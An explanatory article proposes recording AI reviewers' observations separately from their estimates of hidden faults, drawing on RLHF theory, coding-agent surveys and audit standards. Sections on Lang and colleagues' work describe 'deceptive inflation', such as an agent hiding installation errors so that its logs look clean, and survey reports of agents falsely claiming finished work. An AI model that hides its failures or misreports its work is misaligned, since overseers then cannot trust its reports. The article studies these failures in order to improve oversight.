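# Recording Reviewers' Estimates of Hidden Errors and Harms Separately from What They Observed

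## What does it mean to record a latent judgment separately from an observation?

Companies that build AI systems rely on people to judge what those systems produce. A reviewer may score a chatbot's answer, choose the better of two summaries, or decide whether AI-written software goes into a product. Companies use these judgments to train the system, measure how good it is, or decide whether to release a particular output. Reviewers usually don't see everything relevant, and one who has found nothing wrong may still suspect a problem. An ordinary rating form has no place to record that suspicion. The two-part record is a proposed review form that adds one. Its first field, the observation record, holds only what the reviewer saw or checked. Its second field holds the latent judgment, which is the reviewer's estimate of something relevant that they did not observe.

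The proposal bears most directly on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used way of training a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate answers that people wrote. Next they show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. Finally, they use the reward model's scores in place of human judgments, adjusting the language model towards high-scoring answers with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

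The usual mathematics, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, assumes that each answer has a quality score r that nobody observes, and that only the gap between two scores matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a 50% chance of preferring A, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. (Statisticians call r a "latent" reward. That is a quantity an algorithm infers from choices, whereas a latent judgment is something a reviewer writes down.)

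Liu and colleagues illustrate the data with a question about who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer. The annotator may have known the answer, looked it up, or just liked the cautious tone, but the reward model receives the same label in each case.

### The two-part record

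Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes code and runs commands on a developer's behalf, submits a change to the checkout page of an online shop. The change touches nine files. The reviewer reads three, sees that the automated tests pass, and fills in the form:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observation record | Tests pass, 3 of 9 files read |
| Latent judgment | 25% chance of a fault that will reach users |

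Reading three files out of nine is probably not unusual. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who answered, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, point out that an AI-written change can have a polished description and generated tests and still leave the reviewer unsure about edge cases.

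The two entries do not contradict each other. A test can show that a patch is wrong, but passing it does not show that the patch is correct (*Decided or Open?*, 2026). *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 performance fixes that agents had written and maintainers had accepted. Nearly half changed the program's behavior on inputs that the accompanying tests did not cover. These changes were not necessarily faults, but the tests could not show whether they were.

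*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026) provides more direct evidence. METR, an AI evaluation group, had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes, even after an adjustment for their own inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had already merged). They rejected some changes for style and others because the code did not fix the problem. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the proportion may well differ for current ones.

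One of the three things a latent judgment can concern is a hidden error, a fault already present in the output that the reviewer has not found. Whether the fault exists is settled at the time of review, even though the reviewer doesn't know whether it is in one of the six unread files.

An unseen action is something the AI did that left no trace in the output. Wu and colleagues give the examples of a command that deletes data and a file read that exposes secrets, neither of which changes the finished code. In their survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, and only 20% reported logging or auditing what agents did. The reviewer of the checkout change might therefore add a second estimate, such as a 5% chance that the agent read the file holding the payment passwords.

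A downstream harm is damage that results from the output after the review, and it need not involve an error that a perfect reader could have found at the time. The checkout code may work while the shop sells in one currency, then fail when it adds another. Harm can also build up across many changes. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain over time.

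The 25% in the example combines the chance of a hidden error with the chance that it has consequences. The reviewer may think there is a 50% chance that the change contains a fault, and that the company's later checks catch half of such faults before release, which gives 25%. If the field had been for only the chance of "a fault", the reviewer would have written 50% with the same beliefs. So an estimate is hard to interpret unless the form specifies the event.

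### What a score of 7 out of 10 loses

Now suppose the form had a single box and the reviewer wrote 7. A second reviewer reads all nine files, finds no fault but dislikes the variable names, and also gives 7. A third reads three files, finds a small bug in one of them, trusts the rest, and gives 7 as well. The first review calls for reading the other six files, the second for renaming some variables, and the third for fixing a bug. The score doesn't show which response is needed, and a reward model trained on the three scores treats them as the same opinion. If a fault surfaces a month after release, the score also doesn't show whether the reviewer had suspected it.

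A study of AI-written medical notes shows that an overall rating can conceal specific faults. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) had AI judges look for specific defects in 1,446 notes of doctors' appointments that clinicians had rated from 1 to 5. Notes with the top rating still omitted about 21% of the facts of the case, and about 6% of their sentences were unsupported. Where a clinician's comment named a type of defect, the rating had essentially no correlation with the measured rate of that defect (0.01, over 249 pairs). The AI judges make mistakes of their own, and a clinician who gave a 5 may have noticed the omissions and not minded. The study therefore doesn't show that the clinicians had suspicions they would have reported if asked.

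The same study gives a reason to keep the overall score alongside the two-part record. When the researchers split one broad complaint ("content is in the wrong section") into narrower questions, the AI judges raised fewer false alarms on each question, but they were still better at identifying which notes had any problem when asked the single broad question.

### Confidence, preference and guesswork

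Many review forms already record the reviewer's confidence in the decision, which can look like a latent judgment but differs from the estimated chance of an unseen fault. METR's maintainers, for instance, gave a verdict, a reason for any rejection, and their confidence in the decision from 1 to 10. A maintainer can be entirely confident in rejecting a change for its style while thinking the code works. The checkout reviewer can be entirely confident in accepting the change despite the 25% estimate, because the shop can undo it within minutes. Confidence in the decision and a judgment about hidden faults coincide only when the verdict is itself a factual claim ("this change has no fault") and the reviewer states confidence as a probability.

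Even then the number may carry little information. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 programmers assertions, which are lines of code that state what a function's result must satisfy. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 for both kinds of assertion, and it was no lower when they judged wrongly.

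A preference, such as "I would rather have shorter functions", differs from both an observation and a latent judgment because no later discovery can show it to be false. It may still be a good reason for a lower score. The 25% estimate, however, can be tested against later evidence, and a bug report next month can count for or against it.

The hardest thing to distinguish from a latent judgment is a number that doesn't reflect any actual estimate. The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. In the RLHF data examined in the paper, filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's classification of harm for 18.6% of prompts. A compulsory field for latent judgments would invite the same behavior,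 because reviewers would have to enter a percentage even when they had no estimate.

One of ten programmers who thought aloud for Kaufman and colleagues accepted an assertion, saying "maybe I'm missing some subtle detail, but it sounds correct." The programmer expressed doubt but gave no reason for it. Intuition of this kind played a part in 12 of the 50 responses, and 7 of those 12 were wrong. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a form should ask for grounds next to the estimate and accept "no basis for an estimate" as an answer. Reviewers can give grounds other than a clue in the output itself, such as "six files unread, two of them handle refunds" or "one in five of this agent's earlier changes had a fault."

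### Is "this citation looks invented" an observation?

When a citation may be fabricated, the reviewer should record the observation separately from the judgment. The reviewer sees a reference to an article with a certain title, author and journal. If they search two databases for the title and find nothing, that is also an observation. Concluding that the article does not exist is an inference, because databases have gaps and titles can contain typing errors. The two entries might read "no match for the title in two databases" and "90% chance that the source does not exist." Without a search, the first entry would say only "citation not checked", and the estimate would rest on how the citation looks.

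A workable rule is that the observation record should contain only what a second person could confirm from the same material without judging anything outside it. Under this rule, whether "tests pass" counts as an observation depends on how the reviewer learned it. It counts if the reviewer ran the tests or saw the results page. If the agent wrote "all tests pass" in its summary, the observation is that the agent wrote this. The difference matters in practice because 41% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken.

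Conclusions from careful reading are harder to classify. When a reviewer has read a whole function and believes it is correct, it seems safer to record the activity ("compared each condition with the description, found no mismatch") as the observation in the first field and estimate the chance of a missed error in the second. A reviewer can miss an error even after reading everything relevant. On one function in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, only 10% of participants recognized the incorrect assertion as incorrect, although everything they needed was on the screen. A fault that the reviewer can demonstrate, for example with an input on which the code fails, goes in the first field because anyone can repeat the demonstration.

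### Calibration and discrimination

Reviewers' estimates can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the problems turn out to exist. If a reviewer gives each of 40 changes a 25% chance of being faulty and 10 prove faulty, the estimates are well calibrated; if 20 prove faulty, the reviewer was too optimistic. Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to cases that contain a problem than to cases that do not. One common measure pairs every faulty change with every sound one and calculates the share of pairs in which the faulty change got the higher estimate, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

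The two can come apart completely. Imagine three reviewers who each assess the same 40 changes, of which 10 are faulty:

| Reviewer | Estimates | Calibration | Discrimination | Faults among the 10 changes rated riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 25% for every change | Exact | 0.5 | 2.5 on average (all tied) |
| Ben | 90% for the 10 faulty changes, 60% for the 30 sound ones | Poor: average estimate 67.5%, true rate 25% | 1.0 | 10 |
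| Cleo | 70% for 10 changes, of which 7 are faulty; 10% for 30 changes, of which 3 are faulty | Exact | 0.8 | 7 |

A manager could use Ana's numbers to predict how many faults to expect in a month, but not to find them. Ben's numbers are much too high, but they rank every faulty change above the sound ones. Which reviewer is more valuable depends on what the organization wants the second field for.

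### Uses of the second field

Reviewers' estimates can help a team decide what to check again. If the team can recheck only ten of forty changes, it should choose the ten with the highest estimates. Discrimination matters more than calibration for this purpose. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) proposes using probabilities from models in much the same way, to indicate which parts of generated code need the most attention.

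Recording what reviewers believed separately from what they saw can also help in interpreting their ratings during training. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball. If the training system had been given the information that they believed the ball was in the hand, it could have treated the approval as approval of grasping instead of hovering. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, develop the theory of partial observability, where the reviewer sees only part of what the AI did or caused.

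The record could also help an organization learn which reviewers to trust, and for what. Once the organization knows enough outcomes, it can distinguish reviewers like Ana from reviewers like Ben, adjust Ben's estimates downwards, and send him the changes that most need a suspicious reader. This depends on the faults being discovered, which doesn't always happen.

All of these uses assume that reviewers' estimates contain information about what they did not see. No known experiment has tested the whole protocol in AI oversight, from recording the two fields to training a better model or making a safer release. Existing studies have tested parts of it, often in other settings such as auditing and software inspection, where the reviewers, errors and incentives may differ from those in AI review.

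## Why would a training system need to know what the reviewer believed?

A reviewer who sees only part of what an AI system did has to guess at the rest before giving a rating. Ordinary RLHF records the rating but not the guess. If the guess was wrong, the training system attributes the rating to behavior the reviewer did not think they were rating, as with the simulated robot hand that earned approval for hovering in front of a ball. Lang and colleagues worked out mathematically how this affects the trained model and when knowing the reviewer's belief would correct the problem.

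### From observation to rating

In their model, a history s is everything that happened while the AI worked on a task, and G(s) is its true value, meaning the value the reviewer would put on it after seeing all of it. The reviewer gets only an observation o, such as a log or a finished file, and several histories can produce the same one. From o the reviewer forms a belief B(s | o), a probability for each history that could lie behind it. The reviewer then values the observation at the average of the true values, weighted by those probabilities:

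V(o) = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

When the reviewer compares two outputs, the difference in V replaces the difference in r in the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula. People don't average this neatly, but Lang and colleagues consider the assumption generous because they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

Ordinary RLHF doesn't account for what the reviewer believed. In the formal model, the training system has the whole history and treats the reviewer's choices as if the reviewer had it too. With enough comparisons, it learns V(o), the value the reviewer estimates from the observations o, as if it were the value of the history itself. It then trains the AI to maximize V(o), which rewards behavior that looks good to the reviewer, whether or not it is good.

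What looks good can differ from what is good in two directions. The overestimation error of a history is the amount by which V(o) exceeds G(s), or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which V(o) falls short of G(s), or zero if it doesn't. Averaged over everything the AI does, these give

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Training raises the left-hand side. Better work does that, but so does more overestimation or less underestimation.

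Lang and colleagues name two ways for this to go wrong, and define both by comparing the AI's behavior with the behavior that has the highest true value. In deceptive inflation, the AI causes more overestimation than the best behavior would, and also looks better to the reviewer. In overjustification, the AI causes less underestimation than the best behavior would, but its behavior has a lower true value. The AI then makes a better impression while doing worse on something the reviewer cares about.

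Scott Emmons, one of the paper's co-authors, gave Filan a childhood example of each in the interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. In deceptive inflation, a child told to clean the house sweeps the dirt under the couch. In overjustification, the child takes a detour with the broom through the living room, where the parents are trying to watch television, so that they see it. Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything or reason about the reviewer, because it can learn to hide the dirt by trial and error if doing so happens to earn better ratings.

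The main theorem (Theorem 4.5) covers cases where the history fully determines the observation. If ordinary RLHF would choose a behavior that is not truly best over one that is, the chosen behavior must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The chosen behavior has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best one, so by the equation above it must involve more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

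The theorem doesn't establish how often ordinary RLHF goes wrong, because that depends on the reviewer's beliefs and on whether training produces the flattering behavior. In experiments covered in a later section, some trained models did mislead people.

### A hidden installation error

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that installs software while the reviewer sees only the log. The agent first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on the card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a few characters to the CUDA command to discard any error message. Hiding a failure this way subtracts another r points, because the reviewer would object.

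Suppose r is 1 and the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. A log that covers the drivers and nothing after them has two possible explanations. Either the agent stopped after the drivers, for a total of 1, or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a total of −5. A reviewer who gives each explanation 50% values this log at −2. A failure with the error message left in is worth −4. Hiding the failure therefore raises the reviewer's valuation from −4 to −2, while the true value drops from −4 to −5.

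| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value | Value to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The best behavior is to try CUDA and log any errors, but ordinary RLHF selects hiding them. The reviewer overrates hiding errors by 1.5 points on average, so this is deceptive inflation. The reviewer already suspects a hidden failure half the time, but RLHF would select logging errors openly only if that suspicion exceeded 5/(5 + r), which is 83% here.

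More suspicion doesn't solve the problem in general. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after the drivers, and suppose the reviewer is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The reviewer then values stopping at −4.4, when its true value is 1. Ordinary RLHF therefore selects trying CUDA with errors logged, which has a true value of −2.5. The result is overjustification, since the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail because stopping would look like a cover-up.

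The right amount of suspicion also changes during training. Once the agent has learned to hide every error, a silent log always means a failure, and a 50% estimate that suited the earlier agent is badly wrong. Filan points out in the interview that the reviewer's belief shapes the agent. A reviewer who expects deception gets an agent that keeps proving it isn't deceiving them, while one who doesn't expect it gets an agent that deceives. The reviewer is right only if their belief produces an agent that matches it. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between apparent and true value would disappear if the reviewer knew exactly how the current agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, but they call that case unrealistic.

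### Crediting the rating to what the reviewer believed

If the training system knows the belief, it can treat the rating as a rating of the believed event. Take three outputs from a simpler task, in which an installation either succeeds or fails silently. The reviewer can't tell which happened, but records a chance of success next to each rating:

| Output | Recorded chance of success | Rating |
|---|---|---|
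| A | 0.9 | 8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | −6 |

Let x be the value of a success to this reviewer and y the value of a silent failure. If each rating is an average weighted by the recorded chances, then

0.9x + 0.1y = 8

0.5x + 0.5y = 0

0.2x + 0.8y = −6

The middle equation gives y = −x. Putting this into the top equation gives 0.8x = 8, so a success is worth +10 and a silent failure −10. The bottom equation also holds, since 2 − 8 = −6.

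If output A had failed silently, ordinary RLHF would have scored it +8. A system that used the recorded chances would have scored it −10, even though the reviewer never knowingly saw a failure.

Pairwise choices would work almost as well as ratings, because enough of them reveal how much better the reviewer thinks one output is than another. If A is 8 points above B and their chances of success differ by 0.4, a success is worth 20 points more than a failure. Choices cannot show whether a success and a failure are worth +10 and −10 or +15 and −5, but training needs only the difference.

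The recorded chances don't have to be correct. In the interview with Filan, Emmons imagines a reviewer who sees red as blue and blue as red. A training system that accounts for the mix-up can treat a stated preference for blue as a preference for red. Likewise, 0.9 could be far too high for output A, and the calculation would still work if the reviewer believed it when giving the 8. This use of the second field therefore requires an accurate report of the belief behind the rating, rather than calibration or discrimination. A badly calibrated reviewer can provide that, but a reviewer who writes down a number without thinking can't, even if well informed.

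### When the values stay ambiguous

This works only if the reviewer's beliefs vary across outputs. If the reviewer had recorded 0.5 for every output, every rating would give the same equation, 0.5x + 0.5y = 0. Values of +10 for success and −10 for failure would fit, but so would +100 and −100, or −10 and +10, and more ratings would not help to choose between them. The same problem arises with any chance that stays the same across outputs, because every rating then combines the two values in the same ratio.

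Lang and colleagues give the general rule in Theorem 5.2. Even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the reviewer's beliefs, the feedback fits every set of values of the form

G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ is a change in the values that averages to zero under every belief the reviewer forms. (G′ must also be a change that one could produce by altering the rewards for individual states of the computer.) They call the set of possible G′ the ambiguity. If the only possible G′ is zero, the feedback fixes the true values up to the constant, which has no effect on which behavior is best.

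The CUDA example has this ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off the error messages, so the feedback determines only an average of the values of the two kinds of success. A training system could assign a very high value to success with the messages off and a correspondingly low value to ordinary success. These values would still fit every choice the reviewer made, but the resulting agent would hide errors again.

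Lang and colleagues tested the remedy in four small simulations. Two used the CUDA example, and two used an example in which the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation prints nothing, so a log that doesn't mention NumPy can mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried it. The agent can also ask for a detailed log, which the reviewer dislikes reading.

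| Task and true chance of success | Reviewer's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware learning | Best behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | hides errors | hides errors | logs errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | tries, logs errors | stops | stops |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | stops | installs quietly | installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | installs with a detailed log | installs quietly | installs quietly |

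Ordinary RLHF got all four cases wrong, while belief-aware learning found the best behavior in three. The theory accounts for both NumPy successes, because that example has no ambiguity. The third success was a CUDA case where the theory had predicted an ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute it to luck. The reviewers in all four cases were synthetic, and the learning algorithm received their exact beliefs, along with the exact probabilities of their choices in each of the 28 pairs of histories. These tests check that the mathematics works as intended, but they provide little evidence about how people would do.

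People would report their beliefs with some error. Lang and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.4 that small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the learned values, as long as there is no ambiguity to begin with. The errors in the values are larger when the beliefs vary less. Suppose the reviewer's real belief about output A was 0.9 but the form records 0.8. Solving from A and B alone then gives values of about +13 and −13, which are a third too large but in the right order. Now suppose a reviewer with the same values had beliefs of 0.55 and 0.45 about two outputs and rated them 1 and −1. If the form records 0.50 instead of 0.55, the calculated gap between success and failure doubles from 20 to 40. If it records 0.45, the equations have no solution. When reviewers write nearly the same number every time, small reporting errors could therefore make the results unreliable,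 even where the method works in principle.

### Beliefs that fit on a form

No reviewer could write down a probability for every possible history of a coding agent's session. Lang and Forré replace histories with features, higher-level properties the reviewer cares about, such as whether the code has a security hole. Each history has some true amount of each feature, and the reviewer forms a belief about those amounts after seeing the output. The true value of a history is the sum of its features' amounts, each multiplied by how much the reviewer likes that feature. The reviewer's rating is the same sum, using the believed amounts instead of the true ones.

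One of their examples concerns stories for a child called Alice, who may care about rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Alice rates four stories −3, 1, 0 and 4. Her ratings and the amount of each feature in each story are enough to work out how much she values each feature: −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. The installation case above is the same calculation with two unknowns.

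Lang and Forré prove (Theorem 2.11) that the ambiguity disappears if the feature amounts of every possible history can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the amounts the reviewer believed were present. In practice, for each important kind of problem, the reviewer must sometimes believe it is present. In one of their examples, a reviewer rates a set of code samples and misses a security hole in one of them. Since the reviewer never believes that any sample has a hole, the ratings contain no information about how bad a hole is, and a scoring rule that rewards security holes fits them perfectly.

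Adding one sample in which the reviewer spots a hole solves the problem, even though the reviewer still misses the hole in the other sample. To the reviewer, the two samples differ only in that one has a hole, so the difference between their ratings is how much the reviewer lowers a rating for a hole. A training system can then subtract that amount from the rating of the sample where the reviewer missed the hole. Seeded errors, known faults planted in outputs to test reviewers, could supply such samples if reviewers spot the errors.

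A recorded suspicion could serve the same purpose even if nobody finds a hole. If a reviewer puts the chance of a hole at 30% in one sample and 0% in another that seems otherwise identical, the first rating should be lower by 30% of the amount a known hole would lower it. This is the closest the theory comes to the two-part record. A form can reasonably include a field for the chance of a security hole, or the chance that the agent hid an error, but not for a feature that nobody thought to list. The formula also assumes that the effects of features add up, and sometimes they won't. For example, a security hole is worse in code that handles payments than in code that never runs.

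### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Even a reviewer who sees everything that happened may base a rating on a belief about how the agent will act later. Suppose one video shows a self-driving car taking a quick route along a cliff, and another shows it taking a slower route inland. Which route the reviewer should reward depends on how well the car will drive after training. The quick route is better if the car can repeat the cliff drive perfectly, but if it can't, rewarding that route may lead it to drive off the cliff. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give this example in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, where they argue that reviewers judge an action partly by what they expect the agent to do next.

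They prove a limit on the damage from a wrong expectation. If the reviewer misjudges the value of one action by δ because of a mistaken belief about the agent's abilities, the trained agent's expected total reward falls short of the best achievable by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. With γ = 0.9, a misjudgment of 1 point can reduce the expected total by up to 10 points. The proof assumes noiseless choices between single actions and an agent that learns each situation separately, so it doesn't apply directly to a large neural network.

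In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained agents to cross a small grid with two cliff squares. Some agents made random moves that they couldn't suppress, and the synthetic reviewers held different beliefs about how often this happened. When half of an agent's moves were random, the average score was −7.4 with reviewers who knew this and −8.5 with reviewers who assumed perfect control. For agents with no random moves, the average was 7.9 with reviewers who knew this and 3.5 with reviewers who believed half the moves were random. When 10% of the moves were random, however, the average was higher with reviewers who assumed perfect control (3.1) than with those who knew the true rate (1.5).

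They also ran an experiment in which people chose between two videos of a simulated car driving legally, one faster and one more cautious. Beforehand, one group had watched the car drive well, another had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group had watched neither. Of the 259 people recruited, 138 remained in the analysis after attention checks and random removals to equalize the groups, and only answers given with extreme confidence were used. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious videos more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group.

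So there is some evidence, though not strong, that an unrecorded belief can influence ratings even when reviewers see the whole clip. The crash video may also have made people more cautious about driving in general. Dandekar and colleagues did check beliefs separately, by having GPT-4 score participants' written comments on the car's skills, and the comments were less favorable after the crash video. They suggest showing reviewers representative examples of the agent's current behavior. A second field could also ask what the reviewer assumed the agent could do, which would at least show when two reviewers disagreed about the car's abilities rather than its driving in the clip.

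### Conditions for the remedy to work

None of these studies collected a probability from a reviewer and then used it in training. Lang and colleagues treat the reviewer's beliefs as known, as do Lang and Forré. Dandekar and colleagues influenced beliefs but did not record them as numbers.

Lang and Forré suggest two approaches that don't require asking reviewers what they believed. The first uses an AI model's internal representations to stand in for the features, and another version of the model to imitate what a human would believe. That version could be prompted to think like a typical human evaluator or taken from an earlier, less capable stage of training. The second approach is simpler and applies when information is missing from the reviewer's view. It trains the reward model only on what the reviewer saw, then applies it to the full history. Neither approach has been tested in an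 experiment, but either would avoid the extra work of a second field. The two-part record would have the advantage of capturing what a particular reviewer thought about a particular output.

The remedy also assumes that the rating takes the suspicion into account. An organization that separates observation from judgment might instead tell reviewers to score only what they saw. If the reviewer of the three installations saw nothing wrong and followed that instruction, each would get a 10, even with recorded chances of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The only solution to the equations would then make success and silent failure both worth 10, and the training system would learn that hidden failures are harmless. Reviewers can keep the two fields separate, but the overall score has to reflect both.

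Even with the right instructions, reviewers may not average. Someone who hates uncertainty might give output C a −9, and then no pair of values would fit all three ratings. The developer could then tell that something is wrong, but only by collecting more ratings than there are values to solve for.

A more serious condition is that the training system must be able to see what the reviewer could not. The value of −10 for a silent failure is useful only if the system can tell which installations failed. Lang and colleagues assume that the AI has access to everything, and Emmons confirms in the interview with Filan that this asymmetry is a key part of the setup. How realistic it is depends on what the reviewer missed:

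| What the reviewer missed | What the training system would need |
|---|---|
| An unseen action, such as a discarded error message | A complete record of the agent's commands and their results |
| A hidden error, such as a bug in an unread file | The ability to recognize the bug, since having the file is not enough |
| A downstream harm | Information that doesn't exist yet at the time of review |

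The remedy is best suited to unseen actions, but if the developer has a record showing that the installation failed, it would often be better to show it to the reviewer. Lang and colleagues hope their work will encourage developers to make sure that evaluators can see everything. Belief-aware learning makes more sense when the records are too long for anyone to read but software can search them for known events. For hidden errors, the training system needs a bug detector better than the reviewer, and a developer who has one could use it to check the code directly. The reviewer's ratings would then add only information about how much each kind of bug matters. For downstream harms, the system has to wait for the consequences or use feedback that people give once the consequences are known.

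### Outputs that look identical

Recording a belief also can't give the reviewer information that the output didn't provide. Mahran (2026) formalizes this limit in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, assuming that an evaluator's response depends on the input only through what the evaluator perceives. If the evaluator can't tell two inputs apart, anything the evaluator works out from those perceptions, whether a verdict or a probability, is the same for both.

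If 100 changes to the online shop's checkout page look identical to the reviewer, and 25 of them contain a fault in a file the reviewer hasn't opened, the best possible estimate is 25% for each. Like Ana's estimates earlier, these would be perfectly calibrated but no help in finding the faulty changes. An actual reviewer might write 20% in the morning and 30% after lunch, but the variation would be unrelated to which changes are faulty (Mahran counts such randomness as part of the input).

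Emmons makes a similar point in the interview with Filan, using the example of a robot that works in a room without a camera. A reviewer could have perfectly calibrated beliefs about what the robot does in there and still be unable to give good feedback on what it did this time.

Belief-aware learning gets around this limit only because the training system has information the reviewer lacks. It can learn the value of a silent failure from outputs A, B and C, then apply that value to two outputs that look identical to the reviewer, provided it can identify which one failed. A manager who uses the estimates to decide which changes to recheck doesn't have that extra information, so the changes must differ in some way the reviewer can notice, such as an unusually short log or a test that took no time to run. If they don't, the reviewer has to open more files, and may then be able to split the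 100 changes into smaller groups with different estimates.

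## How do auditors and intelligence analysts keep evidence apart from judgment?

Like the reviewer who read three files out of nine, auditors examine only some of a company's transactions before giving an opinion on its accounts. Intelligence analysts draw conclusions from reports that may be incomplete or planted. Both professions have written rules for recording findings and the conclusions drawn from them. Researchers have also tested whether the way auditors write up their work changes what they conclude.

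### Audit working papers

Working papers are the documents an auditor keeps to show what the opinion rests on. Many countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), and ISA 230 covers working papers. The UK edition is the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 230* (2025), published by the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator. Under it, auditors must write enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand the work. For a check of supplier invoices, the record might look like this:

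| Required content | Example |
|---|---|
| Nature, timing and extent of the procedures | On March 3, compared every 20th invoice, starting with number 7, with its delivery note (100 of 2,000) |
| Results and evidence | The 100 invoices are too high by $400 in total |
| Significant matters, conclusions and significant judgments | The other 1,900 invoices probably contain errors at a similar rate |

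Auditors must also identify the items they tested and record who did the work, who reviewed it and when. Another auditor could then pull the same 100 invoices and repeat the comparison, as the observation record is meant to allow.

The US standard, *AS 1215* from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), uses the same test, that an experienced auditor new to the job must be able to understand the procedures, their results, the evidence and the conclusions. The test doesn't list significant judgments separately, but auditors should write more where the work required more judgment, and they must give the basis for their conclusions on every significant issue. An amended version of the standard takes effect on December 15, 2026. In August, the IAASB (2026), the board that writes the ISAs, proposed revisions to three standards but not to ISA 230, so the international rules on working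 papers look stable for now.

Both sets of rules also limit later changes. US auditors must complete the file within 14 days of releasing their report, and UK auditors within 60 days of the report's date. After that they may not delete anything before the retention period ends, and they must date, sign and explain any addition. A two-part record would need a similar rule, because otherwise a reviewer could edit an estimate after a bug report came in and appear to have foreseen the bug.

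Audit files can, however, mix evidence and judgment in the same memo, and auditors don't have to write down every judgment. ICAEW's *Documentation of significant professional judgements*, guidance from a professional body for accountants, explains that they need to document a judgment only where it matters for a proper understanding of the audit. They can also leave out notes that reflect what the FRC calls "incomplete or preliminary thinking". An auditor who suspects a supplier and then drops the suspicion may therefore leave no record of it, although a later investigator might want one.

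The audit rules do cover some doubts. If auditors find information that conflicts with their final conclusion on a significant matter, ISA 230 requires them to document how they dealt with it. Under the PCAOB's rules, the file must include the conflicting information itself, and a team member who disagrees with the final conclusion should document the disagreement. Such a record is close to a latent judgment, but only people who reject the conclusion are expected to make one. A reviewer who agrees with releasing the checkout change but sees a 25% chance of a fault has no disagreement to document, so that estimate could go unrecorded.

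### Known, disputed and projected errors

Auditors call an error in the accounts a misstatement, meaning a difference between what a company reported and what the accounting rules require. In guidance that accompanies the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025), the UK edition of ISA 450, misstatements fall into three groups:

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | There is no doubt about it | The $400 found in the sampled invoices |
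| Judgmental | The auditor considers a judgment by management unreasonable | Management expects 2% of customers not to pay, and the auditor thinks only 5% is defensible |
| Projected | The auditor's best estimate for a whole population, based on a sample | The error in all 2,000 invoices |

The name "judgmental" is misleading here because a judgmental misstatement may not be hidden. The auditor may have seen everything management saw and reached a different conclusion. A latent judgment is most similar to a projected misstatement, which covers errors nobody has seen.

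In the invoice example, the projection takes two steps. The sample contains $400 of error in 100 invoices, or $4 per invoice on average. If the sample is representative, the 2,000 invoices contain about

2,000 × $4 = $8,000

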